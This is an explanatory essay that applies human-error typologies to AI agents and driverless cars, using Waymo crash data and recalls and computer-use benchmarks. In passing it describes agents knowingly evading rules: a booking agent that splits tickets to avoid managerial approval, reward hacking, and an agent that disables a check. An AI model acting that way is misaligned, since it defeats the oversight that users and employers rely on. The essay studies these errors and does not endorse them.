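# Which kinds of AI agent error shrink with capability and which persist

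## Four kinds of error, and how to tell whether one is shrinking

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a task, such as driving a car, filling in forms on a website or changing a company's software. Agents fail in different ways. An agent might misread a number on the screen, or it might read everything correctly and then delete files that its user wanted to keep. A more capable agent, meaning one that can complete harder tasks, usually fails less often on the old tasks, but some kinds of failure may decline more slowly than others, or not at all. This matters when deciding what work to give an agent, because one that has stopped misreading forms may still take bad risks or get around a rule to finish the job.

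Some of the most widely used schemes for classifying human error sort errors by where they arise between seeing a situation and acting on it. The same sorting can be applied to machines. *Mistakes as Epistemic Signatures*, a 2026 conference paper, explores a single typology for artificial and biological agents, because two agents with equal accuracy may have quite different underlying competence.

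### Slips, mistakes and violations

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, the psychologist Donald Norman (1981) examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection. He defines a slip as an action that the person did not intend. In his example, a driver is going to the fish shop by almost the same route as the strongly habitual drive home, and has to remember to turn off. If that intention is too weak at the turning, the driver goes home out of habit.

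In Norman's account, an intention activates a family of stored routines, and each fires when circumstances match its conditions well enough. Slips can arise in three ways. The intention may be vague or rest on a misreading of the situation, as when someone types the word "edit" into a text editor that is in command mode and wipes out the manuscript. The wrong routine may become active or the right one fade, or an active routine may fire at the wrong moment. Norman deliberately left out mistakes, which are errors in choosing a goal, making a decision or solving a problem. In a mistake, the person does what they intended, but the intention was wrong. His later article *Design rules based on analyses of human error* draws the same distinction, counting an error as a slip only if the intention was proper and the result did not conform to it.

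Jens Rasmussen's *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), which drew on the control of industrial plants, divided behaviour into three kinds before classifying errors. Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly without conscious control, like riding a bicycle. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule or procedure. In knowledge-based behaviour, no rule applies, and the person has to reason from an understanding of how the system works. The boundaries are blurred and shift with training. Rasmussen illustrated the difficulty of moving from rules to reasoning with testimony from operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. One told the US Congress that he had interpreted a gauge through the emergency procedure, which covered only the accidents the designers had foreseen. Another said the crew were still trying to work out which procedure to follow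 when nobody had written one for what was happening.

Rasmussen also observed that people state their goal explicitly only at the knowledge-based level. In rule-based work, the goal often stays implicit in the situation that triggers the rule, so a person can follow a routine for years without examining its purpose.

In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, the psychologist James Reason combined the two schemes. He also added the lapse, a failure of memory, alongside the slip, a failure of execution. In his medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. Using the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney trouble is a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who makes no adjustment because they don't know kidney disease calls for one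 has made a knowledge-based mistake.

None of this covers deliberate rule-breaking. In the next chapter, *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, Reason traces his interest in it to the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The planners of the experiment had made mistakes, and an operator's slip had let the power fall too low. But the operators had also knowingly and repeatedly broken safety procedures to finish the experiment. Reason used the term "violations" for such acts, in which the person intends to break the rule but not to cause the harm.

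Research on drivers suggests that errors and violations are different kinds of behavior. In *Errors and violations on the roads*, Reason, Manstead and colleagues (1990) asked 520 drivers how often they did various wrong things at the wheel. The answers fell into three statistical groups: violations, dangerous errors and mostly harmless lapses. Violations declined with age, but errors did not. The researchers concluded that errors reflect how a person processes information, while violations need a social and motivational explanation. *A quarter of a century of the DBQ* (De Winter, Dodou and Stanton, 2015), which reviews research using the same questionnaire, compares the distinction to one between what a driver can do and what a driver is willing to do.

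### Sorting an agent's errors

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a train to a morning meeting and to follow the employer's travel rules. If the timetable shows 07:15 and the agent reads 07:45, it has made a perception error, meaning that it misses or misreads something in front of it. If it reads the timetable correctly but does not know that the user's discount card is invalid before 09:30, it has made a knowledge error, meaning that it lacks a fact or rule it needs, or holds a false one.

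In a judgement error, the agent has the relevant facts and an acceptable aim, but it weighs the risks badly, applies the wrong rule or misjudges its own limits. For example, it sees that a connection allows only four minutes to change trains and that the next train arrives after the meeting has started, but it books the tight connection anyway to save a few pounds. An example of a goal error is an agent that splits the journey into two tickets because any fare above a certain price needs a manager's approval and it wants to keep each ticket below the limit. It has booked the trip competently but knowingly evaded the rule.

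Some failures fit none of the four kinds. An agent might choose the right train but then send a malformed payment command, or press "search" forty times without moving on. These execution slips, which closely resemble Norman's slips, need their own class. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes repeated steps and wrongly invoked tools among its ten types of agent failure. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, reports that tool-calling errors occur more in the names and values an agent fills in than in its understanding of the task. Counting these as knowledge errors would make an agent seem better informed when only its tool interface had improved.

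The four kinds of error match the human schemes only loosely in several places. Neither Norman nor Reason gave perception a separate class. Reason counted misperceptions as slips, as when a train driver sees a red signal as green because it has always been green at that point. Crash investigators, who use five categories of driver error, do distinguish failures to notice from bad decisions. The same distinction is practical for machines because engineers can train and test the reading of a screen or camera image on its own.

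Rasmussen's term "knowledge-based" can also mislead. It refers to reasoning without a ready-made rule, which can fail because the reasoner lacks a fact (a knowledge error) or handles the facts badly (a judgement error). Reason's rule-based mistakes also fall into several kinds. An agent that applies a bad rule makes a knowledge error, and one that applies a good rule where it does not belong makes a judgement error. An agent that does not apply a good rule may have overlooked it or decided to ignore it.

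Violations are the closest human equivalent of goal errors, but the match is imperfect. Many people who break rules at work want what their employer wants. Reason describes British railway shunters who broke the rule book by standing between moving wagons, because some couplings were too short to fasten any other way. An agent with contradictory instructions can similarly be unable to do its job without breaking one, and the breach is then weak evidence about its aims. A goal error also need not break any rule. In reward hacking, a system scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what that measure was meant to capture, and there may be no explicit rule against this.

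Some actions combine two kinds of error. The Chernobyl operators shut down safety systems deliberately but, according to Reason, apparently without understanding the reactor's basic physics. He calls such acts mistaken circumventions. An agent that disables a check because it wrongly believes the check is redundant makes both a knowledge error and a goal error.

Errors usually have more than one cause. Norman thought this was true of most slips. An analysis of 180 events at nuclear plants, which Reason (1990) cites in support of his own account in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, found 387 root causes, a little over two per event. The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of a machine error with several causes. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) apply Rasmussen's levels to the aircraft's MCAS software,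 which lowered the nose whenever a sensor reported a steep angle to the airflow, the autopilot was off and the flaps were in. On two flights that ended in fatal crashes, the sensor reported a steep angle from the start, and the software responded as designed. They argue that a person watching the same signal would have reasoned that an aircraft climbing normally cannot be in a continuous stall, and would have blamed the sensor. It is accurate to call this failure a perception error (a false reading), a knowledge error (no rule for sensors that disagree, which Boeing added afterwards) or an absence of judgement.

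Agents built on language models write out plans and revise them as they go, so judgement and goal errors now need counting in machines too. In 2024, Van Paassen and colleagues thought automation needed only the skill and rule levels because no AI reasoned about its situation and goals, which is no longer true.

### Rate, share and harm

Once the errors have labels, we can measure three things about each class. The error rate is the number of errors in the class per task, mile or run. The error share is the fraction of all errors that are in the class. Harm is the damage those errors cause. The three can move in different directions, as an invented example shows. A weak agent and a strong agent each attempt the same 100 tasks, and each failure gets one label.

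| Class | Weak agent: failures per 100 tasks | Weak agent: share | Strong agent: failures per 100 tasks | Strong agent: share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | 30 | 50% | 4 | 20% |
| Knowledge | 15 | 25% | 3 | 15% |
| Judgement | 12 | 20% | 9 | 45% |
| Goal | 3 | 5% | 4 | 20% |
| All | 60 | 100% | 20 | 100% |

The strong agent makes fewer judgement errors than the weak one, 9 against 12, but their share of failures rises from 20% to 45% because perception errors nearly vanish. The shares alone could therefore wrongly suggest that the strong agent has worse judgement. Only goal errors become more frequent, rising from 3 to 4 per 100 tasks, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, an 80% chance of detecting a true change from 3% to 4% would require more than 5,000 tasks per agent. The fall in perception errors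 would be clear even with 100 tasks per agent. Rare classes of error, which tend to include goal errors, are the hardest to track.

The unit matters as much as the count. Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, a paper on spreadsheets, sets out the arithmetic. If each step is correct with probability c, and errors strike independently, then the chance of at least one error in n steps is 1 − cⁿ. At 98% accuracy, ten steps give an 18% chance of an error. Raise the accuracy to 99.5% and lengthen the job to 100 steps, and the chance is 39%. An agent can therefore make a quarter as many errors per step and still spoil more of its tasks, if its users respond to the improvement by giving it longer ones. (Agents that notice and repair their errors do better than the formula.)

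With invented weights of 1 unit of harm for each perception or knowledge error, 5 for a judgement error and 20 for a goal error, the weak agent in the example does 165 units of harm and the strong one 132. Failures fall by two thirds, but harm falls by only a fifth. If every class had the same weight, harm would fall as fast as failures, so the comparison depends on the weights, and no fixed weights can be right for all settings. Reason argues that the outcome of an error depends far more on the circumstances than on its psychological origin. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is embarrassing, but the same sort of slip at a reactor's controls can help to destroy the reactor. Developers also tend to give more skilled agents riskier work, which increases the harm from each remaining error.

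Studies of drivers suggest that violations predict accidents slightly better than errors do, though the evidence is weaker than it first looked. Parker, Reason and colleagues (1995), in *Driving errors, driving violations and accident involvement*, surveyed over 1,600 drivers and found that a tendency to commit violations predicted accidents, while a tendency to make errors or have lapses did not. De Winter and colleagues later pooled dozens of samples, with more than 57,000 drivers for each measure, and found a correlation with self-reported accidents of .13 for violations and .09 for errors. The correlations are small partly because accidents are rare. In a simulation of five million drivers with an average of 0.16 accidents each, even a perfect measure of a driver's proneness to accidents had a correlation of only .37 with accidents. A short trial of an agent has the same limit, since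 it can measure errors well but still provide little evidence about serious harm.

Harm also depends on whether anyone catches the error in time. Panko estimates that people checking spreadsheets find 85% to 99% of slips, 40% to 60% of faulty formulas and almost none of the errors in the design of the whole model. If people catch agents' errors at even roughly similar rates, an agent that stops making slips is eliminating the errors that people were already catching.

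### Why the labels are uncertain

All of these measures depend on sorting the failures correctly, which is hard even when people made the errors. *Prescribing errors by junior doctors*, a study that used Reason's classes, found that some errors fitted more than one class. Panko points out that Norman, Rasmussen and Reason designed their schemes for watching people at work, and that a researcher who applies them to a finished product should first check that different raters classify the errors the same way. An agent leaves a log of its actions and often some written reasoning, which give raters more evidence than a finished spreadsheet does.

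In many failed runs several steps go wrong, so labellers need a rule for choosing which error to label. The human labels in Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed runs, generally mark the first mistake. Bi and colleagues look for the decisive error, the one that best explains the bad outcome. They warn that stronger agents often repair their early errors, so the first mistake may have had nothing to do with the failure. For example, if an agent misreads a date, corrects it, and then books a non-refundable ticket for a trip the user has described as doubtful, the failure counts as a perception error under the first-mistake rule but a judgement error under the decisive-error rule. As agents get better at repairing errors, the first-mistake rule will make perception errors look more persistent than they are.

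An investigator can also trace the cause further back, to the people who built or ran the system. In the nuclear data, human performance problems made up 52% of root causes, but Reason estimated that operators had initiated only about 8% of them. Most of the others began in maintenance or in management decisions.

Logs are long, so researchers often use another language model to label the errors. Bi and colleagues tested how well this works. They planted a failure of known type at a known step in successful runs, then checked the resulting 303 runs by hand. GPT-5.1 (November 2025) read each run in one pass, with the ten failure types listed in its instructions. It named the right type 18% to 19% of the time and the exact step 2% to 4% of the time. The older GPT-4o was slightly better at naming the type. The team's own method, which converts the log into a structured graph and then checks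 for each type of failure separately, raised GPT-5.1 to about 45% for the type and 30% for the step. Newer models may well do better, and planted failures may be harder to recognise than natural ones. Still, there is little reason to trust a breakdown of errors from one pass by one model unless people have checked a sample.

There is no agreed measure of capability. Studies use model size, model generation, benchmark scores or length of reasoning, and these may not agree. Albayaydh and colleagues cite an evaluation of over 21,000 agent runs in which a higher reasoning setting lowered accuracy in most of the runs studied. Errors could therefore appear to grow with capability if researchers measure it by length of reasoning, but shrink if they compare model generations. Benchmark scores can also be inflated. In one re-analysis of a coding benchmark, an agent's success rate dropped from about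 12.5% to about 4% after the auditors corrected for leaked solutions and weak tests.

### What to expect of each class

Perception errors should fall fastest. A question such as whether an agent read a date correctly has a definite answer that developers can easily check, so they can collect examples and feedback in bulk. Knowledge errors should fall for much the same reason, at least for facts that appear often in training data. Agents should also make fewer execution slips per step. Albayaydh and colleagues report steady improvement in single tool calls and weaker results when an agent must keep track of many calls in a row, though many of their figures come from models that newer ones have surpassed.

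It is less clear whether judgement errors will shrink, because the feedback on them is poor. When an agent books a four-minute connection, the traveller usually catches the train, so training on outcomes could teach the agent that a bad risk was a good one. James Reason noticed the same problem in companies, where managers who push for production get quick, clear results, but information about safety arrives intermittently and often misleads until there has been an accident. The rate of judgement errors will probably fall slowly, and their share of all errors will rise because other kinds fall faster.

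Greater skill gives less reason to expect improvement in goal errors than in the other kinds. Skill helps an agent reach whatever it is aiming at, but does not by itself correct the aim, and it may reveal more ways round a rule. Evidence from humans suggests the same, though only by analogy. Reason describes the typical violator as fairly experienced, not especially prone to error and confident of his own ability. De Winter and colleagues note that drivers with a few years' experience report somewhat more violations than new drivers, although their accident risk drops sharply over the same period. Violations do decline later in life, but Reason attributes this to a growing sense of mortality and the opinions of older friends, which change what people want.

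Things other than skill can correct an agent's aim, most obviously training for safe behaviour. This complicates comparisons between model generations, because a new model usually has both more skill and new safety training, and either could explain a fall in goal errors. The expectation would be wrong if goal errors fell about as fast as perception errors in models that had become more skilled but had received no extra training on what to aim for.

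## Driverless cars and the claim that human error causes most crashes

Driving is a good test of the replacement claim, the argument that replacing a human operator with a machine removes the accidents attributed to human error. It is one of the few jobs in which machines have already replaced people on a large scale, and crash investigators had classified drivers' errors well before that happened. For cars, the claim usually rests on the statistic that drivers cause 94% of crashes.

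### Where the 94% comes from

The 94% statistic comes from a survey by the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its researchers investigated 6,949 crashes between 2005 and 2007, and NHTSA treats 5,470 of them as a nationally representative sample. The figure appears in NHTSA's two-page fact sheet, *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015). For each crash, the researchers normally picked one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the impact. They assigned it to the driver in 94% of crashes, the vehicle in 2% and the road or weather in 2%, and could not tell in the rest.

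NHTSA warns that the critical reason is often just the last failure in a chain of events, and that readers should not take it as the cause of the crash or as blame on the driver. A crash in which the driver brakes too late on a badly lit bend counts towards the 94%, even if the lighting contributed. The researchers also inspected vehicles mainly from the outside, so they probably missed some faults.

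The single label can also mislead in the other direction. Mueller (2022), in *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety*, describes a crash from the survey in which a Toyota Camry going downhill round a bend in the rain hit standing water, spun and struck a utility pole. The researchers gave the bald rear tyres as the critical reason, so the crash is among the 2% put down to vehicles. But they also noted that the driver was going too fast for the conditions, and a more cautious driver, human or machine, might have avoided the crash on the same tyres.

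Missy Cummings, an automation researcher and former safety adviser at NHTSA, also objects to how people use the figure. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she argues that automation moves human error from the driving to the software, where it is harder to deal with. One of her examples is a driverless Cruise car that hit the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. According to Cruise, the software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected readings from a laser sensor that correctly detected the bus. The crash involved both a knowledge error (a false assumption about the length of buses) and a judgement error (relying on that assumption over the sensor). It was also a new error, meaning one that a human driver would rarely make.

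### A third of crashes, if the cars drive like people

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, used the same survey to estimate how many crashes driverless cars would prevent. *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby, 2020) sorts drivers' contributions to crashes into five categories, and a crash can fall into several. The table gives the results and the closest class of agent error for each category.

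| IIHS category | Examples | Closest class of agent error | Share of crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensing and perceiving | Distraction, a blocked view, recognising a hazard too late | Perception error | 23% (no other driver factor) |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, illness, falling asleep | None | 10% |
| Planning and deciding | Speeding, illegal manoeuvres, following too closely | Judgement error, or goal error if the driver knowingly broke a rule | 41% |
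| Predicting | Misjudging a gap or another driver's next move | Mostly judgement error | 17% |
| Execution and performance | Overcorrecting, a poor evasive manoeuvre | Mostly execution slip | 23% |

The researchers assumed that driverless cars would prevent all the crashes in the first two rows, which make up 33% of the total. This was already generous, since it required sensors that worked perfectly. For the other rows they assumed no improvement at all, because they were asking what would happen if the cars took the same risks as people. On that assumption, 67% of crashes could remain. (The last three rows add up to more than 67% because of the overlaps.)

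NHTSA's fact sheet attributed 41% of the drivers' critical reasons to recognition failures, which makes perception look like a bigger part of the problem than the IIHS figure of 23% does. The two shares measure different things. Many drivers who notice a hazard too late are also driving too fast, and the IIHS researchers did not assume that better perception alone would prevent their crashes.

Driverless car companies objected to the study as soon as it came out, saying their cars would avoid far more than failures of perception (Bellon, 2020, *Autonomous Vehicle Firms Dispute Insurance Study's Low Estimate of Crash Prevention*, Reuters). PAVE, an industry coalition, said that, based on the study's own numbers, the cars would prevent 72% of crashes if they did not speed or break the law. The percentages in the later journal version give a similar figure, 74%, if the crashes with a planning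 factor are also prevented. This may be too optimistic, because some of those crashes had another cause that could have been enough by itself.

In *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), IIHS said driverless cars might prevent only a third of crashes if they drove too much like people. The institute was not really predicting this outcome, and it urged designers to put safety ahead of passengers' wish to arrive sooner. The two sides disagreed mainly about how much risk the companies would let their cars take.

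There was also good reason at the time to doubt the generous part of the assumption. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, the first bystander to die in a crash with an autonomous car, according to *Autonomous Vehicles Do We Really Know The Risks* (2022). The IIHS says the system first struggled to identify her at the side of the road, then failed to predict that she would cross, and then failed to make the right evasive manoeuvre. The first failure was clearly a perception error and the second was probably a judgement error. The third could be a judgement error if the car chose the wrong manoeuvre, or an execution slip if it carried out the right one badly.

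### Waymo's record

The largest body of evidence on driverless cars now comes from Waymo, the taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Compared with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The serious crashes are few, about three where human drivers would be expected to have 58, but the difference is too large to be chance.

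The improvement varies a great deal by type of crash. These are the injury crashes, whoever was at fault:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
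| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes are about a sixth of the human total but about half of Waymo's, because the other types have fallen so much further.

The most likely explanation for the smaller fall is that people are driving into the back of Waymo's cars. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers an earlier 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board, includes only one collision in which the Waymo car hit the back of another vehicle. That collision occurred in simulation, after another driver had cut in and braked. If the pattern still holds, most of the 88 crashes began with another driver's error, and better Waymo software could prevent only some of them.

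But a car can contribute to being hit from behind by braking unnecessarily. Cummings describes this "phantom braking" in cars from many manufacturers. She wrote in 2023 that self-driving cars had roughly twice the human rate of rear-end collisions. Waymo's later figures for injury crashes show about half the human rate, but they cover one company and leave out minor bumps, so they don't refute her claim about the industry. Waymo publishes no breakdown by fault, which it regards as a legal question, so it is unclear how many of the 88 crashes followed an unnecessary stop.

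### How fair the comparison is

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and official mileage estimates. Waymo's researchers limit it to passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the counties where the company operates, and give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes because the mileage estimates include both cars in a collision between two human drivers, so counting the collision once would understate the human crash rate.

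The human crash rate also includes an estimate of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA puts at 32% of the total. This adjustment raises the human rate by nearly half. Without it, the fall in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The 95% figure for serious crashes does not include this adjustment.

Most of the difference between cities in Waymo's reported safety gains comes from the human benchmark. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles, but its own rates in the two cities are fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles. The human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

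Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers little driving in snow, because none of its current cities gets much. The mileage data also do not allow an adjustment for time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have not driven enough miles for a statistical comparison. The human benchmark includes drunk, exhausted and reckless drivers, and nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Waymo has therefore shown that its cars are safer than average local driving, which is a lower standard than careful driving.

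Two narrower comparisons help a little. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the gap. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports that Waymo also had fewer crashes per mile than people driving for Uber and similar services in San Francisco.

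Waymo did most of this research itself, which is a fair reason for caution. But companies must report their crashes to NHTSA, and Waymo publishes the data that others need to repeat the calculation. Some critics object to the comparison itself. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes one who argues that a car company should not excuse a crash by pointing to the crashes human drivers would have had, just as the maker of a new cancer drug cannot excuse deaths in a trial by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway.

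The record is also weak evidence about which errors shrink with capability, because it compares a machine with people rather than weaker machines with stronger ones, and Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), an early study of 7.1 million Waymo miles had already found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. The reduction is now 82%, over nearly forty times the distance. The benchmark methods and the mix of cities have changed since the early study, so this does not prove that the software stopped improving, but most of the advantage over human drivers was there early on.

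### Why the reduction exceeded a third

The IIHS estimate of a third and Waymo's 82% are not directly comparable. The survey covered crashes on all kinds of road between 6 a.m. and midnight, if they were serious enough to involve an ambulance call and a towed vehicle. Because it left out overnight crashes, it probably undercounted drunk and sleepy drivers, so a third may be somewhat low even on the study's own assumption. On the other hand, the researchers imagined every car being driverless, whereas Waymo's cars share the road with human drivers who run into them.

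Still, the gap is too large for these differences to explain fully. The assumption that driverless cars would take risks as people do was largely wrong for Waymo. In the IIHS study, 23% of all crashes involved speeding and would not have been prevented by better perception, and 15% involved an illegal manoeuvre. Many of these drivers knew the speed limit and could see the road, but wanted to get somewhere sooner. A robotaxi has none of the social motives that Reason and colleagues saw behind such violations. Waymo designs its cars to keep to the speed limit.

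Driverless cars eliminated a large class of human error without needing better judgement than a person. For example, designers can program the software to obey speed limits. Judgement errors may therefore shrink quickly where someone can specify the right decision in advance, even if they shrink slowly elsewhere.

How much of the 82% came from this is unknown, because Waymo's crash types describe how the vehicles collided, not why. Single-vehicle crashes nearly disappeared, as one would expect with a driver that is never drunk, asleep or speeding. The 96% fall in crashes at intersections suggests that the cars also predict other traffic better than human drivers do, or just wait for larger gaps.

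### Stopping for a school bus, then driving past it

Some driving decisions are harder to specify as rules than a speed limit. In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is showing its flashing red lights or stop arm. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. By late November the Austin school district had recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars, and schools in Atlanta had reported six more. In one case, according to a letter from the Austin district quoted by The Robot Report, the car passed the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

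Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is meant to keep the cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A new release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car out of the way. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all affected cars so that they would no longer prioritize clearing the way over staying stopped. When it filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December, it knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

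This was fairly clearly a judgement error. The cars slowed or stopped, so they had detected the bus. They then applied a sensible rule, to keep out of a bus's way, when another rule should have come first. A wrong prediction about the bus triggered the error, but the cars would have stayed put if the software had ranked the two rules correctly. The main reason for doubt is that the explanation comes from Waymo. The case also shows that newer software can introduce an error that older software did not make. The feature for priority vehicles already existed, and according to Waymo the trouble began only with the new release.

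Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed the update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. But the Austin school district said five of its incidents happened in November, after Waymo had told the district the problem was fixed. Some of these may have involved cars still waiting for the update, which took until 17 November to reach the whole fleet.

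That excuse does not apply to an incident on 12 January 2026, which the US National Transportation Safety Board describes in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing and stop arms out. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, a person the cars can consult in unusual situations, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

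The car's behaviour looked the same as in the autumn incidents, but the error was different. The remote assistant apparently misread the scene, which makes this mainly a human perception error inside an automated system. The car's part is harder to classify. It failed to recognise the signals with enough confidence to act alone, which is a perception error, though it sensibly stopped and requested help. Driving on while the stop arms were still visible to its cameras could also be called a judgement error. The investigators' account is preliminary, so these labels are tentative. Under either label, an update that changed how the software ranks two rules would not have prevented the incident.

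In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the fix was adequate. Reuters' *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the regulator has not published the total and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

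This finding is bad for Waymo, but less damning than it sounds. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months when the update was complete, and much more time has passed since then. Most incidents could therefore fall after the fix even if their rate per mile had dropped. But the fix clearly did not end the problem. NHTSA now wants to establish what caused the later incidents, and nobody outside the company can yet say whether they were judgement errors, perception errors or mistakes by remote staff.

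None of the illegal passes in the recall filing appears in Waymo's injury statistics, because no car hit anyone. A company could report an excellent crash record while its cars regularly broke a rule that exists to protect children. (NHTSA is separately investigating a crash in January 2026 in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.)

### Closed freeways, gates and flooded roads

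Waymo's cars have also driven into freeway construction zones. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, covers 3,871 vehicles and describes two groups of incidents. On two days in April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and entered pre-planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put countermeasures in place. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into the construction area.

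The Phoenix incidents were probably perception errors, since Waymo says the cars did not recognise the signs. A knowledge error may also have contributed, because a car with an up-to-date list of planned closures would not have needed to read the signs. In the Bay Area, Waymo says the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first would be a judgement error and the second a perception error, and it is unclear from the filing whether one or both occurred. The update addressed both by improving recognition, giving construction zones higher priority and reducing speed when a car detects that it may be in one. Because the safety comparison leaves out freeways, its figures would not have changed even if these cars had crashed.

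An older recall is just as hard to classify. Waymo's cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, without injuring anyone. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes the collisions to how its software detected or responded to the barriers, so the errors could be in perception or judgement.

The clearest judgement error occurred on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it anyway.

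All four of these recalls involved, or may have involved, cars responding wrongly to something they had detected. This is weak support for the expectation that judgement errors make up a larger share of errors as perception improves. Recalls are not a random sample of errors, and in three of the four cases Waymo's description is also consistent with a perception error or a wrong prediction.

The company also found the flood problem harder to repair. It corrected the ranking of rules around school buses within weeks of identifying the fault, at least for the case it had diagnosed. But when it filed the flood recall in May 2026, it was still developing a permanent remedy and was using weather restrictions and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood.

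## Computer and office tasks: what weak and strong models get wrong

Waymo's record is a comparison of a machine with people. In tests of office work, researchers can compare weak and strong models more directly, by giving both the same spreadsheet or web form and seeing what each gets wrong.

### Reading the screen

An agent that uses a computer through its screen works in a loop. The software around the model takes a screenshot and passes it to the model, along with the user's instruction and a record of earlier steps. The model outputs an action, such as a left click at a point 840 pixels across and 312 down. The software carries out the action and takes another screenshot. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or runs out of steps. The benchmark Agents' Last Exam (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 14 desktop tools, including clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing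 and waiting.

A model makes a perception error when it misreads the screen, for instance by taking a greyed-out button for an active one. It may also choose the right button but give coordinates that miss it. *Fara-1.5* (2026), a paper on training computer-use agents, calls this a grounding error. It is closer to an execution slip, but some researchers also use "grounding" for choosing the wrong button, so published figures often combine the two errors.

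ScreenSpot-Pro tests only whether a model can locate buttons and other interface elements. The model gets a screenshot of dense professional software and a description of one element, and must give a point inside that element. When the test came out in early 2025, the best model its makers tested succeeded 18.9% of the time. That November, Google reported 72.7% for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 11.4% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

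OSWorld gives models whole tasks to do on a desktop computer, and a script checks the final state of the machine. In the first results, from 2024, the best model completed about 12% of the tasks and people completed about 72%. In *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from autumn 2025, completed 203 of 361 tasks (56%). By spring 2026 the best models had passed the human score on a revised version of the test. Its successor, OSWorld 2.0, has much longer tasks, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours.

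The jump in ScreenSpot-Pro scores fits the expectation that perception improves fast. OSWorld scores are harder to interpret, because an agent can fail a task by misreading the screen, planning badly or misclicking.

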